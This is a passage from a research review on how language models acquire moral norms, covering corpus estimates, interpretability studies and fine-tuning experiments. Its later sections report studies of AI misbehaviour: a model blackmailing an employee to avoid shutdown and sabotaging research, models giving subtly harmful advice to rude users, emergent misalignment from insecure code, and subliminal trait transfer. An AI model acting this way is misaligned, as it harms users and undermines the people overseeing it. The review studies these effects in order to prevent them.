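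Switching filters changes the total by a factor of 1.7, while switching from the low rate to the high one changes it by a factor of 19. Better data on the shares could not resolve the 19-fold difference. Even if every other page on the web carried norms at the same rate as the everyday formats, the unfiltered total would grow only by a factor of 2.5, because the shares can't add up to more than 100 percent. The book fiction in the earlier example would add less than a tenth of a point at the low rate and about 1.5 points at the high one.

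Changing the rate for one format can affect the total more than the choice of filter does. Trager and colleagues' coders found moral content in 37 percent of the Reddit comments, but the researchers had selected the forums and many of the comments for moral interest. Using that rate for comment sections and 4.7 percent for the other six formats raises the unfiltered total from 1.9 to 4.6 percent.

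These totals are a range rather than a measurement because the units differ. The shares are measured in tokens, the low rate in snippets of speech, and the high rate in situations that are mostly one sentence long. Applying a snippet rate to tokens treats every word in a moral snippet as moral and every word elsewhere as neutral.

Length affects the estimate here too, as it did for snippets and conversations. Atari and colleagues classed 2.2 percent of Facebook posts as moral, in a sample where posts averaged 28.6 tokens. By the same arithmetic, a blog post of 1,000 tokens would have up to a 54 percent chance of containing at least one moral stretch of that length. The same coding could therefore support a claim that about 2 percent of the text is moral or that roughly half of the pages are.

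The factor of 19 also doesn't measure the undercount, because the high rate covers more than morality and the low rate already includes some passages without moral words.

### What a direct measurement would take

A researcher could replace these borrowed rates by drawing a random sample of pages from each format and having people or a classifier look for norms. The best classifiers in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) detect whether a sentence expresses any of 19 values with an F1 score of about 0.73. That is good enough for a rough comparison between formats, but if most sentences express no value, the errors could make an estimated total badly wrong.

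Human labels might not settle the matter either. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) argues that people systematically miss moral content that language models detect. An independent expert reviewed posts where models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models in most cases. But posts chosen this way can't show how often models label text as moral when it isn't. The models in the German study of moralizing passages also relied heavily on moral words, which makes them poorly suited to finding implicit norms.

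Johnson and colleagues scored 13 million passages with small models, so scale is not the main obstacle. It would be harder to agree beforehand on what counts as a norm and how long a passage should be. After that, having several people read a sample of a few thousand pages, with "none" as an allowed answer, would show more about how common norms are than another breakdown of the whole web by topic.

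## What trained models know about norms, and whether they need moral cue words

Researchers question trained models or examine the numbers inside them to find out which norms the models have learned. Even an exact count of the norms in a corpus wouldn't show this. Some researchers also vary the wording to see whether a model recognizes a norm only when a word such as "morally" or "steal" points to it.

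### A moral direction in BERT

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word it processes. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with many dimensions and look for a direction that separates good conduct from bad.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, found a moral direction in BERT, an early model trained mainly on books and Wikipedia. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed the direction along which BERT's representations of the questions varied most, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation. They used a phrase's position along this direction as its moral score, scaled so that "kill people" scored −1. The scores correlated well with people's ratings, and the method also worked for longer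 phrases that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction.

This was early evidence that a model can pick up norms without being trained to judge conduct. But the word "should" already prompts the model for a judgment, and the researchers had chosen verbs that earlier work had scored as very positive, very negative or somewhere between. A direction that separates "love" from "kill" might reflect how pleasant things are and have little to do with morality.

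### Moral foundations in base models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) make a stricter comparison in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied seven base models, which have only been pretrained, and their chat versions. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of the five moral foundations. As a baseline, they wrote a similar set, called Social Norms, about breaches of mere convention. The scenarios were of similar length, and the moral ones weren't uniformly more negative in tone, so unpleasantness alone is unlikely to explain a difference between the moral scenarios and the baseline.

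They found the direction for each foundation by subtraction:

direction for care = average hidden state for care scenarios − average hidden state for contrasting scenarios

They then tested the directions on Reddit comments that Trager and colleagues' coders had labeled, without giving the models the labels. They used a standardized Wasserstein distance to measure how well a direction separated a foundation from the baseline. This is the smallest average amount the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group's, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

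The distance between the moral and baseline texts ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across all 35 combinations of base model and foundation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random moral text would outscore a random baseline text about 55 percent of the time at the low end and 69 percent at the high end, compared with 50 percent by chance. The groups therefore overlap heavily, even though the researchers used only comments with clear labels and reported the layer (stage of processing) that worked best in each model. They describe the directions as "highly separable", which seems too generous.

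Still, the directions exist before chat training, and they affect what models write. When the researchers added a direction to the hidden state, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Chat training changed the directions unevenly, strengthening care in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, and weakening all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made some models more consistent. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral text scored below the baseline in about a third of the layers, compared with 4 percent in the chat version.

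### Judgments with and without the word "morally"

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) test moral cue words most directly, in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, where one phrase is better than the other by some standard. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended standards, rated the phrases, and 227 pairs passed. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved another kind of norm, and 40 described things, such as a good or bad harvest, without judging anyone's conduct.

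| Standard | Better and worse version |
|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Taste | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |

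The researchers gave 14 models each phrase as an unfinished sentence ending in either "is morally" or just "is". They measured a model's preference by comparing the probabilities of positive next words, such as "right" and "acceptable", with those of negative ones.

To find the parts of a model that produce the preference, they looked at attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran a model on the worse version of a phrase but copied in one head's output from the better version, and recorded how far the answer moved. This gave each head a share of the total effect:

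share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

Ten heads in each model had already been picked out using a separate set of moral phrases. Their average share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence, was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). If the heads carried 20 percent of the effect on the other pairs, a ratio of 1.00 would mean they also carried 20 percent on moral pairs, and a ratio of 0.90 would mean 18 percent. The 0.90 doesn't mean that the heads work 90 percent as well when the word is missing, because each ratio compares moral pairs with other pairs.

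The ratios show that the models use the same heads to judge mockery, rudeness and carelessness. The heads aren't limited to norms. On phrases where something good or bad merely happens to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle, they carried the same share as on norms when "morally" was absent. In all 14 models, a single direction also shifted every kind of judgment, including judgments of things. The direction in BERT may have been of this general kind.

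The word "morally" strengthens a preference that the models already have. Adding it to the prompt raised the median preference on moral pairs from 0.71 to 1.00 and hardly changed it for other norms. Removing the ten heads took away a median of 23 percent of the preference on moral pairs when the prompt included the word, and 18 percent when it didn't. Both prompts began with two example sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tire bad, so the researchers also tried the phrase followed only by "is". Positive and negative words then received only 2 to 3 percent of the probability, but the models still leaned toward positive words for the better version in 94 to 97 percent of pairs.

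Removing "morally" still leaves some moral vocabulary, since "mocking" is itself a thick term, or close to one. A better test of implicit norms uses 23 sets of twin phrases that differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent, and neither phrase contains an evaluative word. When asked to complete "is a matter of", the models gave moral words more probability for the phrase about harm to others in 84 percent of the sets. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90 percent of the time. So these models can identify a moral matter from the situation alone, at least in very short descriptions.

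The study also used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's hidden state down into a sum of learned features. Researchers often label a feature "moral" if it is active on moral text, but such a feature may be responding mainly to moral words. Liga and colleagues found features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, then swapped the last words of the prompts. In one small Llama model, the features' average activity on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally". The features responded to a prompt about a harvest that ended in "morally" but missed one about a theft that lacked the word. The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models themselves may still distinguish them.

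If models use the same components to judge manners and morals, text about manners may help train their moral judgment. A count of only moral passages would miss that text. This is a conjecture, because a component that a trained model uses for both could have developed mainly from one kind of text.

### Drawing out judgments without labels

A base model often answers moral questions badly because it is built to continue text, not to answer questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether better judgments could be elicited using Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that gives the model no correct answers. The algorithm starts with random true-or-false labels on a few statements, then proposes labels for others. It favors a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the rest, and it penalizes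 contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

The researchers compared the resulting labels with human judgments, including those in the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and other collections. On the Norm Bank, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance without the algorithm, but all four base models reached at least 81 percent with it and beat their chat versions.

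The other source was ETHICS, a set of short scenarios grouped by ethical theory. On everyday moral judgments, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbor's dog expired meat, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67 to 96 percent for a Mistral model. Gains were smallest on utilitarian items, where the model picks the more pleasant of two experiences, and Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 52 to 60 percent. One of these items compares two accounts of playing hide-and-seek with a little brother, who giggles in one and gets tired enough to nap in the other. People could reasonably disagree about which is more pleasant, so a low score may be due to the question as much as to the model.

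The results are good evidence that pretraining alone gives models a lot of knowledge about everyday norms. They are weaker evidence about implicit norms, because the statements to be labeled use words like "wrong", "polite" and "reasonable". Both collections had also been public for years, so some items and answers may have been in the training data.

One of the tests did vary the wording: models judged statements that people of some group "have" a certain right, or "should have" it. They rejected far fewer of the statements with "should". The researchers interpret the difference as social bias that weakens when a statement expresses an ideal. But "poor people have the right to own property" can also be read as a factual claim, and "should" rules out that reading. Here the cue word may help simply by making clear that the question is about norms.

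### Noticing what nobody points out

People who write test questions usually show the model what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that moral test cases leave out irrelevant details, use verbs like "steal" and "lie", and end with a dilemma. The researchers ran two experiments with six chat models to see how much this helps.

In each experiment, the models and members of the public read 12 short cases and listed the morally relevant features. Almost 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model. The first experiment used published cases, and four of the six models did better than the public at identifying the relevant features. For the second, the researchers wrote new cases, removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant detail. One of these cases, which never mentions neglect, describes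 a volunteer who sees three thin children in threadbare clothes while inspecting a home for a rescue cat. He reports it to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else.

Three models now did worse than the public, and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of winning a comparison fell from 53 percent in the first experiment to 41 percent. The human answers were better than typical ones, though, because the researchers had chosen the best of several for each case.

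We can't attribute the drop to the missing moral words alone, because the new cases were also cluttered and unfamiliar, whereas the models might have seen the published ones in training. Comparing the same cases with and without those words would isolate their effect, but neither experiment did this.

Newer models handle distracting material well. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 cases with and without distractions such as irrelevant details, emotional stories and unrelated chat histories. The models listed the relevant features of each case, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were in meaning, where 1 is identical. Similarity averaged 0.80 to 0.86 between a model's lists for the clean and cluttered versions of a case, compared with 0.57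 to 0.69 between its lists for unrelated cases. Distractions often changed how many features a model listed but rarely changed what the list was about.

The new cases were full of loaded language, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result about it. The researchers had a model build the themes from the eMFD, rejected cases that scored too low for moral words, and favored those that scored highest. A model that relied entirely on moral words could have done well on these cases. The researchers also acknowledge that a list can be stable but vague.

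### Inferring a value from choices

People also reveal values through their choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models infer a user's values from those choices or only more superficial preferences. In the examples, a user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally, so value and style predict the choices equally well. The test then separates the two by offering an agent that avoids harm but writes informally and one that promotes justice but writes formally. The score is the share of test questions on which the model expects the user to follow the value.

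Across nine models the score was 0.30, where choosing at random would give 0.50. Every model scored below chance, and increasing the number of examples to 40 made no difference. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Having models reason step by step lowered the score to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning was mostly about the superficial features.

A low score in the basic test isn't clearly a mistake, because the examples don't show whether the user cares about harm or about formal writing, and someone could reasonably guess the latter. Stronger evidence of a failure comes from a version that told models to follow the underlying value, where the score rose only to 0.33. When the researchers told models which values the options embodied, the models matched them accurately. That suggests the models understood the values but had trouble working out which one guided a series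 of choices until someone named it.

The researchers checked their materials with people, who correctly predicted a user's choice in 91 percent of cases. But those people already knew which value the user preferred, so there is no human score for the full task. The nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones, so the result may not hold for newer models.

### Tracing judgments to training documents

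None of these methods can show which texts a model learned from. Finding a direction for care in a base model shows that the model learned it during pretraining, but not whether it came from sermons, novels or arguments on Reddit.

*One Model, Many Morals* comes closest to tracing a model's moral judgments to their sources. It searched OLMo 2's training data for text that matched the model's answers to moral questions. Across 26,382 English answers, only about 3.1 percent of the words were in matching passages. The matches were mostly in the reasoning, seldom in the final verdict, and were equally common in correct and incorrect answers, so the model was not reciting memorized judgments.

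Of the matching documents, 96.4 percent came from pretraining, 0.8 percent from midtraining and 2.8 percent from later training. More than 90 percent came from a general web crawl. Web pages make up most of the training data, so a search on almost any subject would probably give a similar result, and these figures are weak evidence that the model learned its morals from the open web. The study does not compare them with figures for answers about other subjects, such as cooking or chess.

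The search also favors explicit moral language. When a model explains why an action is wrong, it makes an argument, so its wording is most likely to match pages that contain arguments. To find out whether a model learns anything from stories that leave their norms unstated, researchers have to change its training data and retrain it.

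## Training on text that shows a trait without stating it

Several teams have trained models on texts that show a trait without naming it, then checked whether the models' behavior changed. Repeating pretraining for each test would cost too much, so they have mostly used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples.

### Learning norms from a comic strip

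An early study used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Two boys face the same everyday situations, and Gallant always behaves properly while Goofus doesn't. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took the text of strips from 1995 to 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns and labeled each of 1,387 sentences by which boy was acting. The labels therefore marked each action as proper or improper, even when the sentence contained no moral word. A later release, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), adds the drawings and also takes its labels from the characters.

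The researchers trained several programs on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. BERT classified 91 percent correctly, compared with 61 percent before this training and 82 percent for a group of 20 people. It probably beat the people because it had also learned patterns particular to the strip, which the people had no chance to study.

The training carried over less well to other stories. People labeled events from *Plotto*, an old handbook of plots for writers, as normative or not, and BERT's labels matched theirs 74 percent of the time without further training. But the precision and recall reported by Frazier and colleagues imply that about three-quarters of the events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done about as well. BERT had still learned something useful, since its answers correlated with the labels at 0.34, where guessing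 would give 0. The labels were also imperfect, because people were told to consider whether the behavior would be surprising, which isn't the same as being wrong.

A program like this needs the labels to learn to recognize conduct the strip presents as good. A language model trained on the strip would get no instruction to prefer Gallant, and it would have to predict Goofus's next action just as often as Gallant's.

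### Liking spreadsheets without saying so

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests training without such labels. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on short stories about people, then checked whether the Assistant took on the characters' traits outside the stories. In the experiment most relevant to unstated norms, the characters liked spreadsheets.

The researchers generated these stories in two steps. First, a model wrote a dialogue in which one character helps another, either with a spreadsheet or through a difficult event such as losing a job. The helper gives good advice and never expresses a preference. A second model then added narration, with instructions to show through posture, gestures and metaphor that the helper liked or disliked the task. In one story, Reese's fingers stop above the keyboard when Shan asks for help with a spreadsheet, and Reese then explains correctly what to do.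 Separating the steps let the researchers vary the narration while keeping the dialogue the same.

Some of the narration stated the preference, so two other models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the stories and extracted every passage about how the helper felt. The researchers removed a story if either model found a passage that named a preference, such as "a posture of someone leaning into unwanted labor". They kept passages like "Her grip tightened on the pen, knuckles pale."

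The filter's instructions still allowed narration that named a character's feeling, such as dread, as long as it didn't name an attitude to the task. A reader who learns that a man feels dread when someone mentions a spreadsheet can easily infer that he dislikes spreadsheets. The stories are therefore a good test of whether a preference has to be stated, but a weaker test of learning from bare facts like those about Tom and the dog.

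The researchers made three sets of 4,000 stories. In the first, helpers liked spreadsheet tasks and disliked giving emotional support. In the second, they had the opposite tastes, and in the third, the narration was neutral. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on each set by training it to write the stories in reply to a user's request. They then asked the Assistant which task it would prefer in each of 400 pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. They also asked about tasks that the stories didn't cover, such as solving a hard Sudoku or picking a romance novel to suit someone's mood.

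| Training | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting books and other media |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral stories | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Even neutral stories changed the answers a little, so the right baseline is the neutral-story figure of 43 percent. Stories about liking spreadsheets raised the choice of spreadsheets by 23 points, and stories about disliking them lowered it by 27. On the untrained tasks, stories about liking spreadsheets raised the choice of logic puzzles by 25 points, but stories about disliking spreadsheets lowered it by only 4.

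The result was similar for a second pair of subjects, Latin and botany. Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin 81 percent of the time after training on stories in which helpers liked Latin, and 22 percent after training on stories in which they disliked it. The difference extended to the choice between Ancient Greek and zoology, where the model chose Ancient Greek 84 and 28 percent of the time, respectively.

GPT-4.1 chose spreadsheets 67 percent of the time after fine-tuning on the "likes" stories and 19 percent after fine-tuning on the "dislikes" stories. But it chose them only 24 percent of the time before fine-tuning, and neutral stories also made it choose them substantially less often. So for this model, the "dislikes" result may have little to do with body language.

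### Ruling out copied phrases

The model fine-tuned on stories can't have produced the spreadsheet result just by repeating phrases from them, because no character says that they prefer one task to another, and the Assistant had to state a choice.

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* makes copying unlikely for a different reason, which is that the test conversations covered subjects the stories didn't, including medicine and home safety. In some of its stories, a helper gives good advice until the other person insults them, and subtly harmful advice afterward. The narration doesn't comment on the change, so a reader has to notice that the advice is bad. Only 100 of the 6,000 stories used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 showed this trait. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 percent of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. After fine-tuning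 on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

Some of the 16 percent may reflect a milder fault, in which an Assistant gives safe advice and then backs down when an angry user seems to reject it. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In this test, GPT-4.1's rate of unsafe answers stayed near zero after training on the set with 1.7 percent harmful stories, and was clearly higher only when a third of the stories showed the trait. Kimi-K2.6 gave unsafe answers even at 1.7 percent, in 3 to 22 percent of cases depending on the scenario. This weakens the claim that a very small share of such stories is enough for GPT-4.1.

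These checks rule out the copying of words, but the spreadsheet result could still have a shallow explanation. The model may have learned to associate spreadsheets with pleasant words and answered from that association, without taking on anyone's preference. Experiments with two opposed kinds of character offer a way to tell whether a model has learned such an association or a preference.

### Whose traits the Assistant takes on

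The researchers gave characters odd habits that a model would be unlikely to pick up by accident. In half of the stories, a friendly, competent helper starts talking about bees after someone tells them not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive helper who wants to get out of the conversation starts talking about crows. The researchers also trained on a version with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

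The Assistant adopted the friendly helper's habit in about 50 percent of test conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10 percent. If the model had learned only that animal facts follow a prohibition, it should have picked up both habits about equally. The researchers use the term "affinity effect" for the Assistant's tendency to take on more from characters who resemble it. The effect was smallest when the other character was polite but asking for help. In that case, the Assistant adopted the helper's habit in about 30 percent of conversations and the other character's in about 20 percent.

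The model had also learned the dismissive helper's habit, which became the more common one when the researchers told the model to play a dismissive character. A base model, which has no built-in Assistant, showed a similar pattern when prompted to play either a helpful character or a sarcastic one called Fred. The model seems to have learned what each type of person does, then used the habits of whichever type it was playing.

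Resemblance can come from something unexpected, such as a link to an elite university. In another set of stories, helpers differed only in the university named on a mug, a sweatshirt or a similar object. The Assistant adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities in 49.6 percent of conversations and other helpers' habits in 21.7 percent. With other animals and amounts of narration, the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. It nearly vanished for Kimi-K2.6 when the researchers fine-tuned the model with larger adjustments at each step.

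The same method changed GPT-4.1's moral opinions. Characters argued either that people alive today deserve priority or that future generations matter just as much. GPT-4.1 favored the second view in 54.8 percent of its answers when the characters arguing for it came from elite universities, 27.5 percent when the researchers assigned universities at random, and 21.1 percent when the elite characters argued for the first view. All three datasets contained the same arguments, so the difference came from who made them. But the characters stated their views outright, so this is evidence about a character's influence, not about implicit norms.

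The affinity effect makes it harder to estimate a text's influence by counting the norms it conveys. Tom's lie and the shop's apology for a late order each convey a norm, so a count would treat them alike. But the shop's employee is polite, helpful and answerable to a customer, and so is much more like the Assistant than Tom is. The apology might therefore affect the Assistant's conduct more than the lie does. This is a guess based on experiments with bees and crows. If it is right, the most influential examples may be scarce, because few private messages like the apology reach a training corpus.

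In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not influence models significantly more than stories about humans did. This is relevant to developers who train models on both stated principles and stories about well-behaved AIs.

### Insecure code and bad character

Training on text that isn't about anyone's conduct can still affect a model's conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws but no words that a moral dictionary would count. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), after 6,000 such examples a model would praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 20 percent of responses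 for GPT-4o and about 50 percent for GPT-4.1.

The study's most informative control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Betley and colleagues found that the broad misbehavior largely disappeared, so the flaws alone can't have caused it. A teacher who asks for flawed code gets what they wanted, but giving it without warning to someone who needs working code could harm them and breaches an unstated norm about what a programmer owes a client. The model's later conduct depended on whether the examples breached that norm.

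According to one explanation, the model treats the examples as evidence about the character who is writing. A programmer who quietly hands over dangerous code is probably careless or malicious, so the model shifts toward playing such a person on every subject. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters, and one of these, a "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. That seems too few to teach a model ethics from scratch, so the examples probably changed which character it played and left its knowledge of norms much the same.

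The explanation fits the stories about bees less well. The insecure code appeared in the Assistant's own answers, so it was direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. The stories were about other people, and no familiar type of person responds to a prohibition by talking about bees. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model instead matches situations. On this account, it learns during training that a helpful person who hears "don't" then speaks in a certain way. A chat with a user puts the model in a similar internal state, so it produces the same kind of speech.

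### Why lists of numbers are a different case

In subliminal learning, a trait passes between models through text that appears to have no connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the phenomenon in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a clear account of the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
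3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A model that picks up a love of cats from a teacher model's number sequences is poor evidence that models learn implicit norms, because no reader could find that trait in "412, 533, 654". The information is in slight differences between the numbers this teacher writes and those it would have written without the trait.

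Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the teacher and student starting as identical copies. Training the teacher to love cats, for example, slightly changes its parameters, which changes the lists it writes. Training the student to produce the same lists pushes its parameters in roughly the same direction, so it acquires the preference too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of the effect depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers.

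A student model picks up a teacher's trait much more readily when the two share a starting point, though this isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students of Pythia, a small model, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 percent of students gave the animal their teacher preferred a higher probability than any control did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting values and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent of students beat every control, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

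The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained the whole student instead of a small add-on called LoRA, although Tang and colleagues did obtain it by training the whole student. In one case, a student named wolves in 50 percent of answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 percent when they were blank. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling or paraphrasing the training data destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues found an exception in Pythia, where lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect. A reader still could not learn anything about animals from those frequencies.

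A norm in a story should still be clear when someone paraphrases the story. Readers would object to Tom's lie even if someone retold it in other words or in Dutch, and even if their upbringing differed from the writer's.

Subliminal learning raises a doubt about the spreadsheet stories, because some of the preference might have passed through a hidden signal rather than through the descriptions of hands and faces. Kimi-K2 wrote the narration, and it is an earlier relative of Kimi-K2.6, the model the researchers then trained. It had instructions to convey a liking or a dislike, much as the teacher has instructions to love cats. The result with GPT-4.1, a model from another company, makes a hidden signal less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered prose. A version in which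 people rewrote the narration in their own words would be more convincing. The university stories largely avoid the problem, because the researchers wrote them with a blank and filled in the name afterward.

### From small datasets to ordinary text

Models wrote the training text in all of these fine-tuning experiments except the comic-strip study. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether human writing has the same effect. They searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment. Many of these pages were about villains, domination and manipulation. They then turned the best matches into answers to invented questions, cleaning up the text but keeping its content and tone.

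Fine-tuning on these human-written answers didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. When the training data was new questions and answers that a model wrote from the same pages, the rate was as high as 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Pairs written from random pages gave 4.0 percent in the same model. So the content of the pages mattered, but only after a model had rewritten it. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the human text failed because people had written it or because a web page is an odd reply to a question.

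The stories about bees and crows influenced a base model that trained on them as plain text, so the question-and-answer format isn't always essential. But the influence was substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining. This result is relevant to an objection by Minder and colleagues, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. The spreadsheet experiment used 4,000 stories with almost the same plot, and every helper in a set had the same tastes. Novels are much less uniform, and their characters include generous liars, honest bullies and helpers who hate their jobs.

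The experiments also came after pretraining, when the models already understood body language and their training data had probably included thousands of characters who dislike paperwork. The stories may have taught the Assistant which of these characters to resemble without teaching it anything new about people. Fine-tuning a pretrained model can't show whether pretraining on stories builds an understanding of people in the first place.

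Preferences for spreadsheets or Latin are also morally neutral, and choosing a task from a list involves no temptation. A closer test would use stories in which a helper grows uneasy whenever someone asks for help with a misleading letter, but the helper never objects and the narrator never mentions honesty. The researchers could then ask the Assistant to write such a letter and see whether it hesitates. If the stories also included characters who enjoy the deception, the researchers could see whose example the Assistant follows.

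## Training on text that states values and reasons

A model fine-tuned on stories can pick up a helper's liking for spreadsheets even if no story mentions it. Developers who want a model to be honest can take a more direct approach and train it on text that states that honesty matters and explains why. Several teams tested such text in 2026, and most found that it helped. But stating a value usually also changes other things about a text, such as its length, its format and the conduct it describes.

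### Refusals with more and less reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from harming people to protect their own goals. In one test, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across the three tests.

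The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. That lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then had a model write new responses under extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and the best set lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

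Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their sample transcripts suggest a narrower conclusion, because the assistant voices ethical concerns both with and without the extra instructions. In the transcript written without them, it calls its situation an ethical dilemma and rejects sabotage because that "would compromise my integrity". In the transcript written with them, it discusses its obligations at greater length and plans to object openly to an unfair performance measure. The study therefore compares transcripts that contain some moral reasoning with transcripts that contain more. The extra instructions also changed what the assistant planned to do, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

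In the most efficient training set, which was less like the test, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the test. Both led to a misalignment rate of about 1 percent. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

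In one example, which the researchers picked at random, an engineer at a power grid asks whether automatic defenses against hackers should be allowed to cut more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, suggests acting fast only where the effects are easy to reverse, and says the decision belongs to people who know the grid. The answer conveys norms of caution and accountability and gives reasons for them, but it contains hardly any words that a moral dictionary would list. The training set as a whole seems to contain a lot of reasons and less moral vocabulary.

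The last step in producing the data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no training. The dilemmas were the same and the assistant still gave advice, so most of the benefit came from what the rewritten answers contained.

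### Stories and expository documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents before teaching them to chat. Some discussed the constitution, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large mixture of the two lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller experiment, 14 million tokens of stories alone lowered misalignment significantly, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

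Adding about 12,000 stories to the expository documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. However, the mixture with stories was also larger, and adding more documents of any kind tended to help. Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison between equal amounts of stories and exposition, so the result doesn't show that stories are more effective. They also compared several kinds of expository text and got the best results from imitations of ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and from open-ended discussions of the constitution.

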